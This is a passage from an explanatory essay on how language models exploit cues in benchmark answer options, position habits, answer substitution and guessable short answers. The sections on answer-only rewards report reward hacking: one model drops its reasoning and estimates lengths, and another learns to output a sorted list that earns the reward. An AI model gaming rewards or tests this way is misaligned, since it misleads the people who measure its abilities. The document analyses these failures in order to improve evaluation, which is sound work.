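Prompting a model without the question shows only which cues it happens to use. To search for cues more thoroughly, Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's training set if it had one, and otherwise on a random half of the test items. They measured accuracy on items the model had not seen. The last column of the table shows their results after the correction for chance from the previous section.

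| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only classifier | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images, and the trained classifier got half of them right without seeing the image or the question. GoldenSwag is a selection of HellaSwag items meant to have fewer flaws. Models prompted with only the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher.

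MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten. This lowers the score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. A model that solves 40% of the items and has a guess rate of 0.41 on the rest scores about 65%, compared with 46% if it guesses blindly on the rest. An ordinary model's guess rate may be much lower than 0.41, because it hasn't been trained on the benchmark's cues. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

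The classifier's accuracy is a lower bound on how well anyone could do without the question. With two options, the best possible accuracy is

(1 + D) / 2,

where D is the total variation distance between "correct answer first" and "incorrect answer first". D is 0 if the two arrangements are statistically identical and 1 if it is always possible to tell them apart. A classifier that reaches 83% shows that D is at least 0.66, up to sampling error. One that reaches 50% shows nothing, since a better classifier might find a cue that it missed. Chandak and colleagues also treat their scores as lower bounds on the share of items that a model can solve without the question. The corrected column is a fairer estimate of that share, because the raw scores include lucky guesses.

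Options written by language models, such as the extra distractors GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro, seem to make the problem worse. On a version of MMLU from YourBench, a tool that has a model write both the questions and the options, the classifier scored 61%, against 39% on the original. A likely reason is that two writers differ in style. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the incorrect ones, so a classifier only has to recognise the human writing. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a single model wrote all the options for YourBench.

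A model may also write differently when asked for a wrong answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone is enough to identify most of them. Some distractors are simply poor. The *BenchMarker* audit flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 7% in MMLU. It also flagged distractors that were actually correct answers in 22% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 10% in MMLU.

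### Do the cues matter when the question is there?

A model that can choose the right option without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. To test this, Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set from six commonsense datasets. They searched for pairs of questions where the correct answer to each was also a distractor for the other, and made those two answers the only options for both. The two questions therefore have the same options but different correct answers. A model that ignores the question and always picks the same option gets one of each pair right, so it scores 50%.

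They found 820 such questions and tested 12 open models on them, showing both the question and the options. The models ranked almost the same on this contrast set as on the original datasets. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Of the 66 possible pairs of models, about four changed order with five examples and about three with ten. Balepur and Rudinger concluded that none of the models owed its rank mainly to choices-only shortcuts.

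That is good evidence about rankings but weaker evidence about scores. If every model used the cues to a similar extent, all the scores would be too high and the ranking would stay the same. The models also date from before reasoning models became common, which Raman and colleagues found are especially good at exploiting options when they can also see the question.

Similarly, *BenchMarker* found that removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten more recent models, whereas removing items with several writing errors moved some models by up to two places. On average, the models were no more accurate on the shortcut items than on the others. This accuracy result is only weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless, because the items with shortcuts may differ in difficulty from the rest.

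### TruthfulQA before and after its repair

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that many people answer incorrectly because of a misconception. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark was originally meant for models to write their own answers, so it stored many paraphrases of each answer to help graders recognise a match. The multiple-choice version reused these answers, with one correct option and four or five incorrect ones, and the original software compared the probabilities that a model gave to each. Other testers later showed models all the options at once. Several incorrect options were often paraphrases of each other, which made the correct one stand out.

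In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (posting as TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% with the question hidden. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that has one correct and one incorrect option. The classifier of Chandak and colleagues got its 83% on this new version, even though there is no odd one out between two options.

Namjoo and colleagues found that much cruder methods also work on it. They described each answer with six numbers: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, the average length of its tokens, and how varied its vocabulary is. A logistic regression on these numbers correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers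 open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

This pattern arises because the benchmark asks about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to such questions is often "No". But a model that tends to deny things in general would therefore look more truthful than it is.

Counting negations can't reconstruct a question, so the 68.9% must come from surface cues. The *BenchMarker* figure of 6% is compatible with this if strong models usually infer the question and don't need the cues. A weaker model, or one trained on similar items, might depend on them.

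Namjoo and colleagues then removed the pairs that contributed most to the cues, leaving 476 of 790. On these, the six features gave an accuracy of 52.2%. The cleaning targeted those same features, so the result doesn't rule out other cues that a larger classifier could learn.

### Positions and worked examples

A choices-only score can beat 1/k even if the text of the options contains no cue. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from an exam for Ukrainian judges. On 8,128 four-option items, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the question. It answered A on 92% of them, and A was correct on 29%.

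Ovcharov corrects for this by calculating the score a model would get from its slot preferences alone. If the model picks slot j at a rate qⱼ, and the correct answer is in slot j for a share pⱼ of the items, the expected score is the sum of qⱼpⱼ over the slots. This is the chance term in Cohen's kappa, with the answer key as the second rater. For Llama 3.1 8B, the expected score is 28.7%, which accounts for all but half a percentage point of its actual score.

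Moving the correct answer between slots accounts for position habits without a formula. Ovcharov placed it in each of the four slots in turn, on 400 of the items. If a model ignores the text, its accuracy with the answer in a given slot is the rate at which it picks that slot, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracies ranged from 12% in the first slot to 65% in the last and added up to 143%, so it strongly preferred the last slot but also used the text. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference, and its accuracies added up to 201%, an average of about 50%.

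Worked examples in the prompt can also reveal the answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, created NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words. Each has four options, also random words, and a "correct" answer chosen at random, so a model should score 25%. But the researchers included five worked examples in the prompt and put the correct answer in the same position in the examples as in the test question. Two of the 13 models, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron-Cascade-8B, averaged above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

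These models were copying a pattern from the examples, and gpt-oss-20b's reasoning explicitly mentioned the earlier answers. The high scores are therefore weak evidence about cues in the options of ordinary benchmarks, where the correct position varies. Nowak and colleagues write that all the models scored about 25% when the answers were in their original random positions. Their detailed results list scores of up to 99.4% for that condition, but the averages listed there are only possible if each model had four runs. Since there are four possible positions, the column is probably mislabelled and shows results for one of the fixed positions.

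When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, the averages for the two models fell to 54% and 49%. Most of the other models came much closer to 25%. The models could still copy the shared position, but this was harder when the answer was no longer a letter.

### Filtering out the items that leak

One repair is to delete every item that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov tried this on all 11,990 items of the judges' exam, showing Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for each item, in eight random orders. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items. Blind guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Ovcharov discarded the items that Haiku got right at least five times, which left the 8,128 used above. Haiku's choices-only accuracy on the remaining items was 20.4%, which is below chance.

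The filter did not work for stronger models. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the remaining items and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10.5 and 8.1 points above what would be expected from their position habits. The other 14 models that took no part in the filtering all scored within about 3 points of what would be expected from theirs. Testing only weaker models would have suggested that the remaining items could not be answered without the question.

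Ovcharov tested simple explanations and found little support for them. No rule based on position or length scored above 30.1% on the full exam. A search for the opening words of each option in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws identified the correct answer 12.8% of the time. To check for memorised items, Ovcharov hid one distractor and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, but without the question, neither did better on those items than on the others.

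The most likely explanation is that the strongest models know enough law to recognise a true statement. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the Civil Code. On LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the options have no legal content because they are references, such as "i and iii", to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on LEXam without seeing the question.

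An exam item is supposed to test whether the candidate can answer a particular question. Recognising correct law is a real legal skill, and GPT-5.6's score of 51.5% does not suggest ignorance, but a model with only that skill would fail an item in which all four options were true and only one answered the question.

### Hazardous-knowledge tests

Cues in the options can also distort claims about safety. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers who want to remove such knowledge from a model try to lower its score on these questions without lowering its scores elsewhere. If the options contained no cues, a model that had lost the knowledge would score about 25%.

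A model can beat chance on the biology questions without any knowledge of biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of them, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. The small model gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of those 172, it also chose the correct option in all 24 orders when the question was left out.

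O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether removing texts on dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer. They trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50% on the biology questions. That is 25 points above blind guessing, and always choosing the longest option would gain 17 of those points. A filtered model that scored 42% might therefore know nothing dangerous, even though the filtering would seem to have mostly failed. The same cues could make a new model look more dangerous than it is. They also complicate tests in which an attacker retrains a filtered model, since a higher score could mean that the model has regained the knowledge or that it has learned to pick long answers.

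O'Brien and colleagues therefore had three models answer the biology questions from the options alone. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%), whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. They kept the other 868 questions as a more robust subset, which should be a fairer test for the 6.9-billion-parameter models in their study. The subset may still contain cues that stronger models can use, since GPT-5.6 answered half of the judges' exam correctly from the options alone, even though the model used to filter that exam had found no cues in it.

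## How do models use the options when they also see the question?

As with the earlier cubic, a model asked which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is a root of x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 can substitute each option instead of solving the equation. The results are −12, −20, −18 and 0, so the answer is 5.

Testing the options in this way is different from eliminating them or picking the one nearest to a computed answer. A whole-number root of this polynomial has to divide 10, so elimination rules out 3 and 4 but leaves a guess between 2 and 5. A model that estimates the root at 4.8 and can't find 4.8 on the list might pick 5, the nearest option. Where an answer is easy to check, substitution raises g to 1, while elimination down to two options raises it to 0.5. How much picking the nearest option helps depends on how far apart the options are and how wrong the model is.

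A careful examiner can fix a correct option that is suspiciously long, but substitution works even on a flawless item if the model can see the question.

### Plugging in the answers

Raman and colleagues noticed models testing the options instead of solving the problem while building *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning. In one item, a wallet maker has to decide how much extra capital to invest, and the cost grows with the square of the investment. The intended method is to write profit as a function of the investment and find where its derivative is zero. GPT-4o instead calculated the profit for each of the four options, 0.44, 0.14, 1.1 and 0.09. The profits are about 7.10, 7.01, 6.64 and 6.97, so it correctly chose 0.44. The researchers spot-checked correct answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on profit maximisation, and all of them used this shortcut.

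Even with the shortcut, the models weren't good at the task. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on these questions. When it had to finish its reasoning before it saw the options, it scored 27.1%, about 2 points above chance. When models had to write the number themselves, none got more than 10% right.

Options also help models notice mistakes. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question first, and if their answer isn't on the list, they try again or check the options one by one. All the models they tested wrote longer responses when they could see the options.

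When a model's answer isn't among the options, the model can choose the closest one instead of correcting its mistake. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume reversibly at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy change, 2.88 J/K, didn't find it among the ten options, and chose the closest one, 3.2 J/K.

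Seeing the options sometimes lowers a model's score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe other people believe. The reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before answering, improved substantially. When they could see the options, they had often dropped a step-by-step deduction to look for reasons to support one option or another. But Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off got worse without the options, falling from 55.7% to 51.0%.

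### Options before, after or never

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks to find out how general the advantage is. They removed the options from multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU and added options to free-form ones such as MATH, mostly using wrong answers that other models had given. Models saw the options before they began to reason, only after reasoning, or never.

Their measure of exploitation compares accuracy with the options in view from the start (A_MC) with free-form accuracy (A_FT):

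E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% in free form. Then E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, which is the difference between the model's 90% and the 70% that the solve-or-guess formula predicts for a blind guesser. To reach 90%, the model must choose the right option for three quarters of the questions it can't answer in free form, so its g is 0.75.

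E is a poor way to rank strong models because no score can exceed 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% in free form, which limits its E to 0.17 on four-option questions, whereas a model that scores 40% could reach 0.45. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, so E mostly ranks them by how badly they do without them. This may be why the three highest E values belong to reasoning models with fewer than 14 billion parameters.

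The gains of 30 to 40 points mentioned earlier are for models above about 50 billion parameters, and reasoning models gained more. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 25 models, the gains were 20 to 30 points. For a model that scores 60% in free form, blind guessing accounts for only 10 points of the gain.

Picking the option nearest to their own answer accounted for about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without. That figure may be too high if it includes coincidences, since the correct option will sometimes happen to be the closest to a wrong answer. The share was much larger for some other models, up to 86% for Gemma 3 12B. It also depends on the material. In *STEER-ME*, where answers are mostly numbers, picking the nearest option explained most of the difference between writing an answer and choosing an option after the reasoning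 was finished.

The timing of the options matters too. The earlier version of the paper concluded that multiple choice is still a good proxy for free-form ability if models reason only before they see the options. This is hard to arrange with reasoning models because they reason again once the options appear. Raman and colleagues counted a reasoning model's answer as correct if it was right either in free form or after the model saw the options. Scored this way, the models did better than when they had the options from the start.

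Raman and colleagues found that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. In the counting problem, a model that forgets to subtract the overlap gets 475. But a model that gets 460 for an unrelated reason would also choose 475 if it picks the nearest option.

### When the correct answer is missing

A model that has worked out the answer should notice if it isn't among the options. Raman and colleagues tested this by replacing one option in each question with "No other option is correct". They replaced the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and a wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always chose the new option would score no better than one that guesses at random.

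Most models scored 2 to 15 points lower when they reasoned first and then chose from a list with the placeholder than when they saw the ordinary options from the start, and the smaller models dropped the most. This comparison changes when the options appear as well as what they contain, so the placeholder may account for only part of the loss.

The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the placeholder on 58% of the questions where it was right and 6% of those where it was wrong. Raman and colleagues say most reasoning models behaved similarly, but their table includes exceptions. QwQ-32B, for example, chose the placeholder about 37% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so its choice did not help distinguish the two.

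When the question was hidden, reasoning models chose the placeholder 56% of the time and other models chose it 30% of the time, though it was correct 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question. The placeholder also cut their lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Some of that drop must come from choosing the placeholder too often, so the drop alone doesn't show that the placeholder removed the cues.

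A model might also pick a wrong option because the instructions tell it to pick one. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models questions with no valid option. Models that had been through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, often chose an invalid option, while base models, especially the larger ones, were better at refusing. A low score on placeholder questions can therefore reflect instruction-following as well as dependence on the options.

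### Why ten harder options don't reliably help

With ten options instead of four, a blind guess succeeds less often, but the correct answer is still on the list. A model can find it by substituting each option into the question, which takes ten calculations instead of four and is little extra work for a computer. Extra distractors make elimination harder only if they seem plausible to the model. A model that can immediately reject eight of ten options has a g of 0.5, the same as one that rejects two of four.

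Raman and colleagues compared MMLU with its ten-option successor, MMLU-Pro, by hiding the questions and correcting each score for chance. The corrected scores were usually lower on MMLU-Pro. But reasoning models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU, and two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. These results concern cues in the options and don't show how well ten options prevent substitution, which a model can do only when it sees the question.

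*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared five answer options with eleven while keeping the question visible. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the longer list didn't significantly change the scores of the stronger models, GPT-4o and the Llama models, but it lowered the scores of some others. On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, it significantly changed every model's score.

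### What the reasoning traces show

A model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes before answering, should show which of these methods it uses. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* examined such traces, mainly with the question hidden. Across 36 combinations of 12 models and three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden. Ovcharov also found little benefit with the question hidden. Making Claude Sonnet write out its reasoning on the judges' exam raised its score from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be noise.

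We would expect this pattern if reasoning models gain by checking the options against the question, but also if reasoning simply helps them solve the question, so it doesn't establish either explanation.

The researchers sorted 180 traces on school science questions by strategy. Models were more likely to fail when their traces relied on shallow cues or didn't support the chosen answer. When models tried to guess the hidden question, their guess matched the original in 83% of the traces that led to a correct choice and 9% of those that led to a wrong one.

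Shallow cues sometimes worked. One item asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out.

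A trace doesn't necessarily describe accurately how a model reached its answer. These traces passed three checks: models mostly gave the same answer with reasoning as without it, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time, and cues that the researchers had planted appeared in the traces. The researchers still treat the traces only as soft evidence.

### How much of the gap has other causes?

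A model can score higher with options without exploiting them. The options may clarify a vague question, the grader may reject correct free-form answers, or the model may know part of the answer.

The 27-model study is vulnerable to the first two objections. Raman and colleagues removed unsuitable questions by searching for phrases such as "which of the following" and for unfinished sentences, which left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues screened the same benchmark more strictly. They used a language model to cut it to about 5,500 questions, and two annotators then checked 800 of those by hand. They kept only the 493 that both annotators considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer. Many of the 7,130 questions are therefore probably unfair without their options.

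Raman and colleagues also graded free-form answers strictly, using a program that handles numbers and algebra but doesn't recognise paraphrases. The code printed in their paper rejects 42 when the reference is 42.3, because it compares whole-number answers to one decimal place. To partly make up for this, they had models match their own free-form answers to an option, and gave credit if either the answer or the chosen option was right. After they also subtracted what the models gained from the options alone, all but one of the models in this comparison did better when they saw the options from the start. But the matching step was unreliable for some models. Qwen2.5-32B chose the wrong letter for 67.5% of the questions it had already answered correctly.

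Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They gave models 670 atmospheric science problems with four options, and the same problems without options, where the model had to write a program to compute the answer. The computed answer normally had to be within 5% of the reference. To test whether strict grading explained the gap between scores in the two formats, they also accepted answers within 20%. Separately, they corrected the multiple-choice scores for blind guessing. The table shows how many points of the gap each adjustment removes.

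| Model | With options | Computed | Gap | Looser grading | Blind guessing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 34.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 30.5 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 44.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 38.3 |

Errors in the answer key mattered more than either adjustment. The problems came from 67 templates, and Ran and colleagues found faults in 19. Removing those templates reduced the remaining gap from 20–39 points to 12–27 across the six models they compared. When the key is wrong, a model that computes the right answer is marked wrong, but a model that sees the options may still choose the keyed one. Having to write code probably doesn't explain the gap for strong models, which scored within about 3 points of their usual results when they answered Ran and colleagues' own problems without code. The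 responses also include cases where a model reached the same badly wrong value in both formats and, when it had options, chose the nearest one. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 48 sound templates remained.

Chandak and colleagues found that model scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% without the options, even on the 126 of 198 questions that were specific enough and had a single answer. A language model graded the responses and accepted paraphrases, so ambiguity and strict grading are unlikely to explain that drop, though ambiguity could account for a lot of the gap on the full set. The best model scored 60% in free form on the 126 questions. Blind guessing among four options on the remaining 40% would add about 10 points to such a model's score.

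*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) graded answers by meaning and found a smaller gap. Six chatbots answered 150 news questions, scoring 86.9% with five options and about 71% in free form, so E is about 0.10. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats.

Accuracy drops more on medical questions when the options are removed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models averaged 82.3% with options and 50.9% without, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. Ambiguity could also explain part of the drop, since a question about the next step in treatment may have several defensible answers.

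Partial knowledge is the hardest explanation to rule out, because E counts all of it as exploitation. In *STEER-ME*, some models failed to multiply one consumer's demand by the number of consumers until the size of the numbers in the options prompted them to. They could do the calculation and needed only a hint. Ruling out wrong options can also take knowledge of the subject. For the model that scores 90% with options and 60% without, always narrowing the choice to two and then guessing would give an E of 0.10, half of the actual 0.20. To get the other half, it would have to recognise answers that it couldn't produce.

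A result from Chandak and colleagues is evidence against recognition as the main cause of the multiple-choice advantage, at least in mathematics. They showed Qwen2.5-7B the options for hard MATH problems one at a time, and counted a problem as solved only if the model accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. It solved about 50%, compared with about 52% in free form, and scored much higher on ordinary multiple choice. Judging every option correctly is a demanding standard, but the result suggests that much of the advantage comes from comparing the options and knowing that exactly one is right.

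## Are yes/no answers, small integers and other short answers safe from guessing?

A model can often guess the right answer to a question without options if only a few answers are plausible. Leaving out the options does stop it from comparing them, substituting them into the problem or picking the one nearest its own answer. But "Is the number greater than 400?" still has two possible answers, and a question that asks how many of five meetings fit into one morning has at most six, from zero to five.

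Several attempts make guessing much more effective. Researchers who want to know whether a model can solve a problem at all often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Suppose there are m possible answers and the model picks one at random each time. One guess misses with probability 1 − 1/m, and k independent guesses all miss with probability (1 − 1/m)^k. This gives

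pass@k = 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Answer space | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 16 integers | 6.3% | 40.3% | 98.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 integers | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 22.6% |

If a model flips a coin to answer each yes/no question, at least one of its eight attempts will be right 99.6% of the time (its pass@8). With 16 possible integers, 64 random guesses include the right one 98.4% of the time, but with 1,000 integers, only 6.2%. A high pass@k on a small answer space is no evidence of ability. For this reason, some researchers count a response only if its reasoning is also correct.

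Real guesses can be right far more often than the formula predicts, because plausible answers cluster. In the earlier counting problem, the check accepts any integer from 0 to 999, but no competent model will answer 3 or 997, and a rough estimate gives 429. A model that guesses at random within 10 of that estimate has 21 candidates instead of 1,000, and 64 guesses will include the correct answer, 428, about 96% of the time.

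Clustering can also work against the guesser. A model that answers 429 on all 64 attempts is wrong every time if the correct answer is a different number. If a model always guesses the usual answers for a type of question, extra attempts help mainly on questions where one of those answers is correct.

### Checking the number or checking the schedule

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two puzzles for which a program can check both the numeric answer and the whole solution.

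The first puzzle lists activities with start and end times and asks for the size of the largest set without overlaps. In one example, five activities run from 06:09 to 07:24, 07:13 to 08:23, 07:29 to 09:28, 08:24 to 10:18 and 04:48 to 06:14. The largest set is the fifth, second and fourth activities, so the answer is 3. The second puzzle asks for the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, the longest selection of numbers, in their original order, where each is larger than the one before. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is also 3.

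The lists had 5 to 16 rows, so the number could not exceed 16, and it was usually much smaller. In a random ordering of 16 different numbers, the longest increasing subsequence averages between five and six. The schedule is much harder to guess, since there are 4,368 ways to choose 5 activities out of 16. Alam and Rastogi kept only puzzles with one best solution, so they could compare the model's schedule or subsequence directly with the stored one.

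Before training, the model answered each of 462 scheduling puzzles 256 times. Its pass@256, the share of puzzles with at least one correct response, was close to 100% for the integer answer and 14% for the exact schedule. Random guessing among 16 integers would also give almost 100%, so the first result is not evidence that the model could schedule. The 14% slightly understates its ability, because the right activities in the wrong order counted as a failure.

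Alam and Rastogi also scored the model by majority vote, counting only the most frequent of its 256 answers. More samples don't help a random guesser here, since its most frequent answer is still right only 1 time in m. The next table gives the results on scheduling.

| Model | Number, majority vote | Schedule, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Trained on a reward for the number | 68% | 34% |
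| Trained on a reward for the exact schedule | 74% | 72% |

A reward that a guess can earn still taught the model something real. The program never looked at the schedule, and yet the pass@256 for exact schedules rose from 14% to 64%. But a check of the number alone would have put the trained model at 68%, twice its score on the schedule. When the reward depended on the schedule, the gap almost disappeared. (Alam and Rastogi also give a pass@256 of about 60% for the models with schedule rewards. That can't be right alongside a majority vote of 72%, because a correct majority answer is itself one of the 256.)

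On the subsequence puzzle, by contrast, a model rewarded for the number alone stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave only a short final answer. Its majority-vote accuracy on the number improved, and it gave nearly the same number every time, but it remained poor at finding the subsequence. Alam and Rastogi then set aside a tenth of the reward for the right format, including a section of reasoning. The responses stayed long, and nearly all now contained Python code, up from 35% before training. But the model didn't work through the code to get its answer, and its subsequences were no better. Only a reward for the subsequence itself helped much, raising majority-vote accuracy on the exact subsequence from about 8% to about 40%.

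Alam and Rastogi suspected that the model had learned to estimate the length from simple features of the list rather than to find subsequences. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the reported number from features such as the length of the list, how often it rises, and the results of a few crude search methods. These features explained none of the variance in the reported numbers before training, and 74% after training with the answer-only reward.

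That is weak evidence that the model was estimating. The crude search methods come close to the true length on short lists, so the same features should also predict the numbers of a model that solved every puzzle. Models trained on the sequence rewards, which found the subsequence far more often, were even more predictable, at 78% and 84%. The poor subsequences and the collapse of the written reasoning are better evidence of estimating.

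Checking more of the response can also go wrong. The standard method for the scheduling puzzle begins by sorting the activities by end time, so Alam and Rastogi tried rewarding a correctly sorted list. The model learned to give that list as its final answer, and its accuracy on both the number and the schedule fell to nearly zero. After 30 updates with the sorting reward, switching to the reward for the number no longer helped, even on the training puzzles.

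These results come from a small model on two artificial puzzles, although Llama-3.1-8B showed similar trends with the answer-only reward. They don't establish how often a larger model would estimate an answer it could work out.

### Questions with answers that are hard to guess

An examiner can keep short answers but choose questions whose answers are hard to guess. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, does this. Its answers are often integers or symbolic expressions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains, and a program scores only the answer. The designers asked for problems where the chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the mathematics is below 1%, but contributors differed in how strictly they applied this requirement.

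A 1% limit on the chance of a correct guess works well for one attempt but rather poorly for many. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed 47% of the time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives some evidence that the actual rate is much lower, at least on the hardest problems. A researcher drew ten problems that GPT-5 had failed in all of its first 32 attempts and ran each one 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them. At 1% per attempt, a thousand attempts should give about ten lucky hits, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 23,000. These ten problems may be unusually hard to guess, though, because the draw excluded any that GPT-5 had already guessed.

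The reference answer also has to be right. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

A strong model can also make an educated guess instead of a random one, by calculating small cases, spotting a pattern and extrapolating. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives an example from a variant of a public FrontierMath sample problem, which depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. Deep Think, a Google model, sometimes remembered the formula. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by working out small cases and guessing the general rule. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath's actual problems are harder than this one and are designed to resist this strategy.

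A large answer space gave no protection on one problem in the same evaluation. In this problem, from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a snail has to cross a board with 2,023 columns, where hidden monsters block some of the squares. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across. Trying one column after another takes at most 2,023 attempts, so the answer could be any integer from 1 to 2,023, and ten blind guesses would find it about 0.5% of the time. The answer is 3, which Deep Think gave in four of ten tries, with completely incorrect reasoning each time. It may have been guessing that a contest problem has a surprisingly small answer, or it may have seen the answer in training, since the problem was public before its knowledge cutoff. In either case, a check of only the final answer would have scored it at 40%.

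Mathematicians who reviewed correct FrontierMath solutions found milder faults. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Ken Ono was generally favourable about a solution to his problem but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on one problem the model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

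I wouldn't call any of these a lucky guess. Finding the right preprint is what a mathematician would hope to do.

### Right answers by the wrong method

A handful of reviews can't show how common such shortcuts are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the frequency of shortcuts in 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems came from science and mathematics olympiads, the physics benchmark PHYBench, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts.

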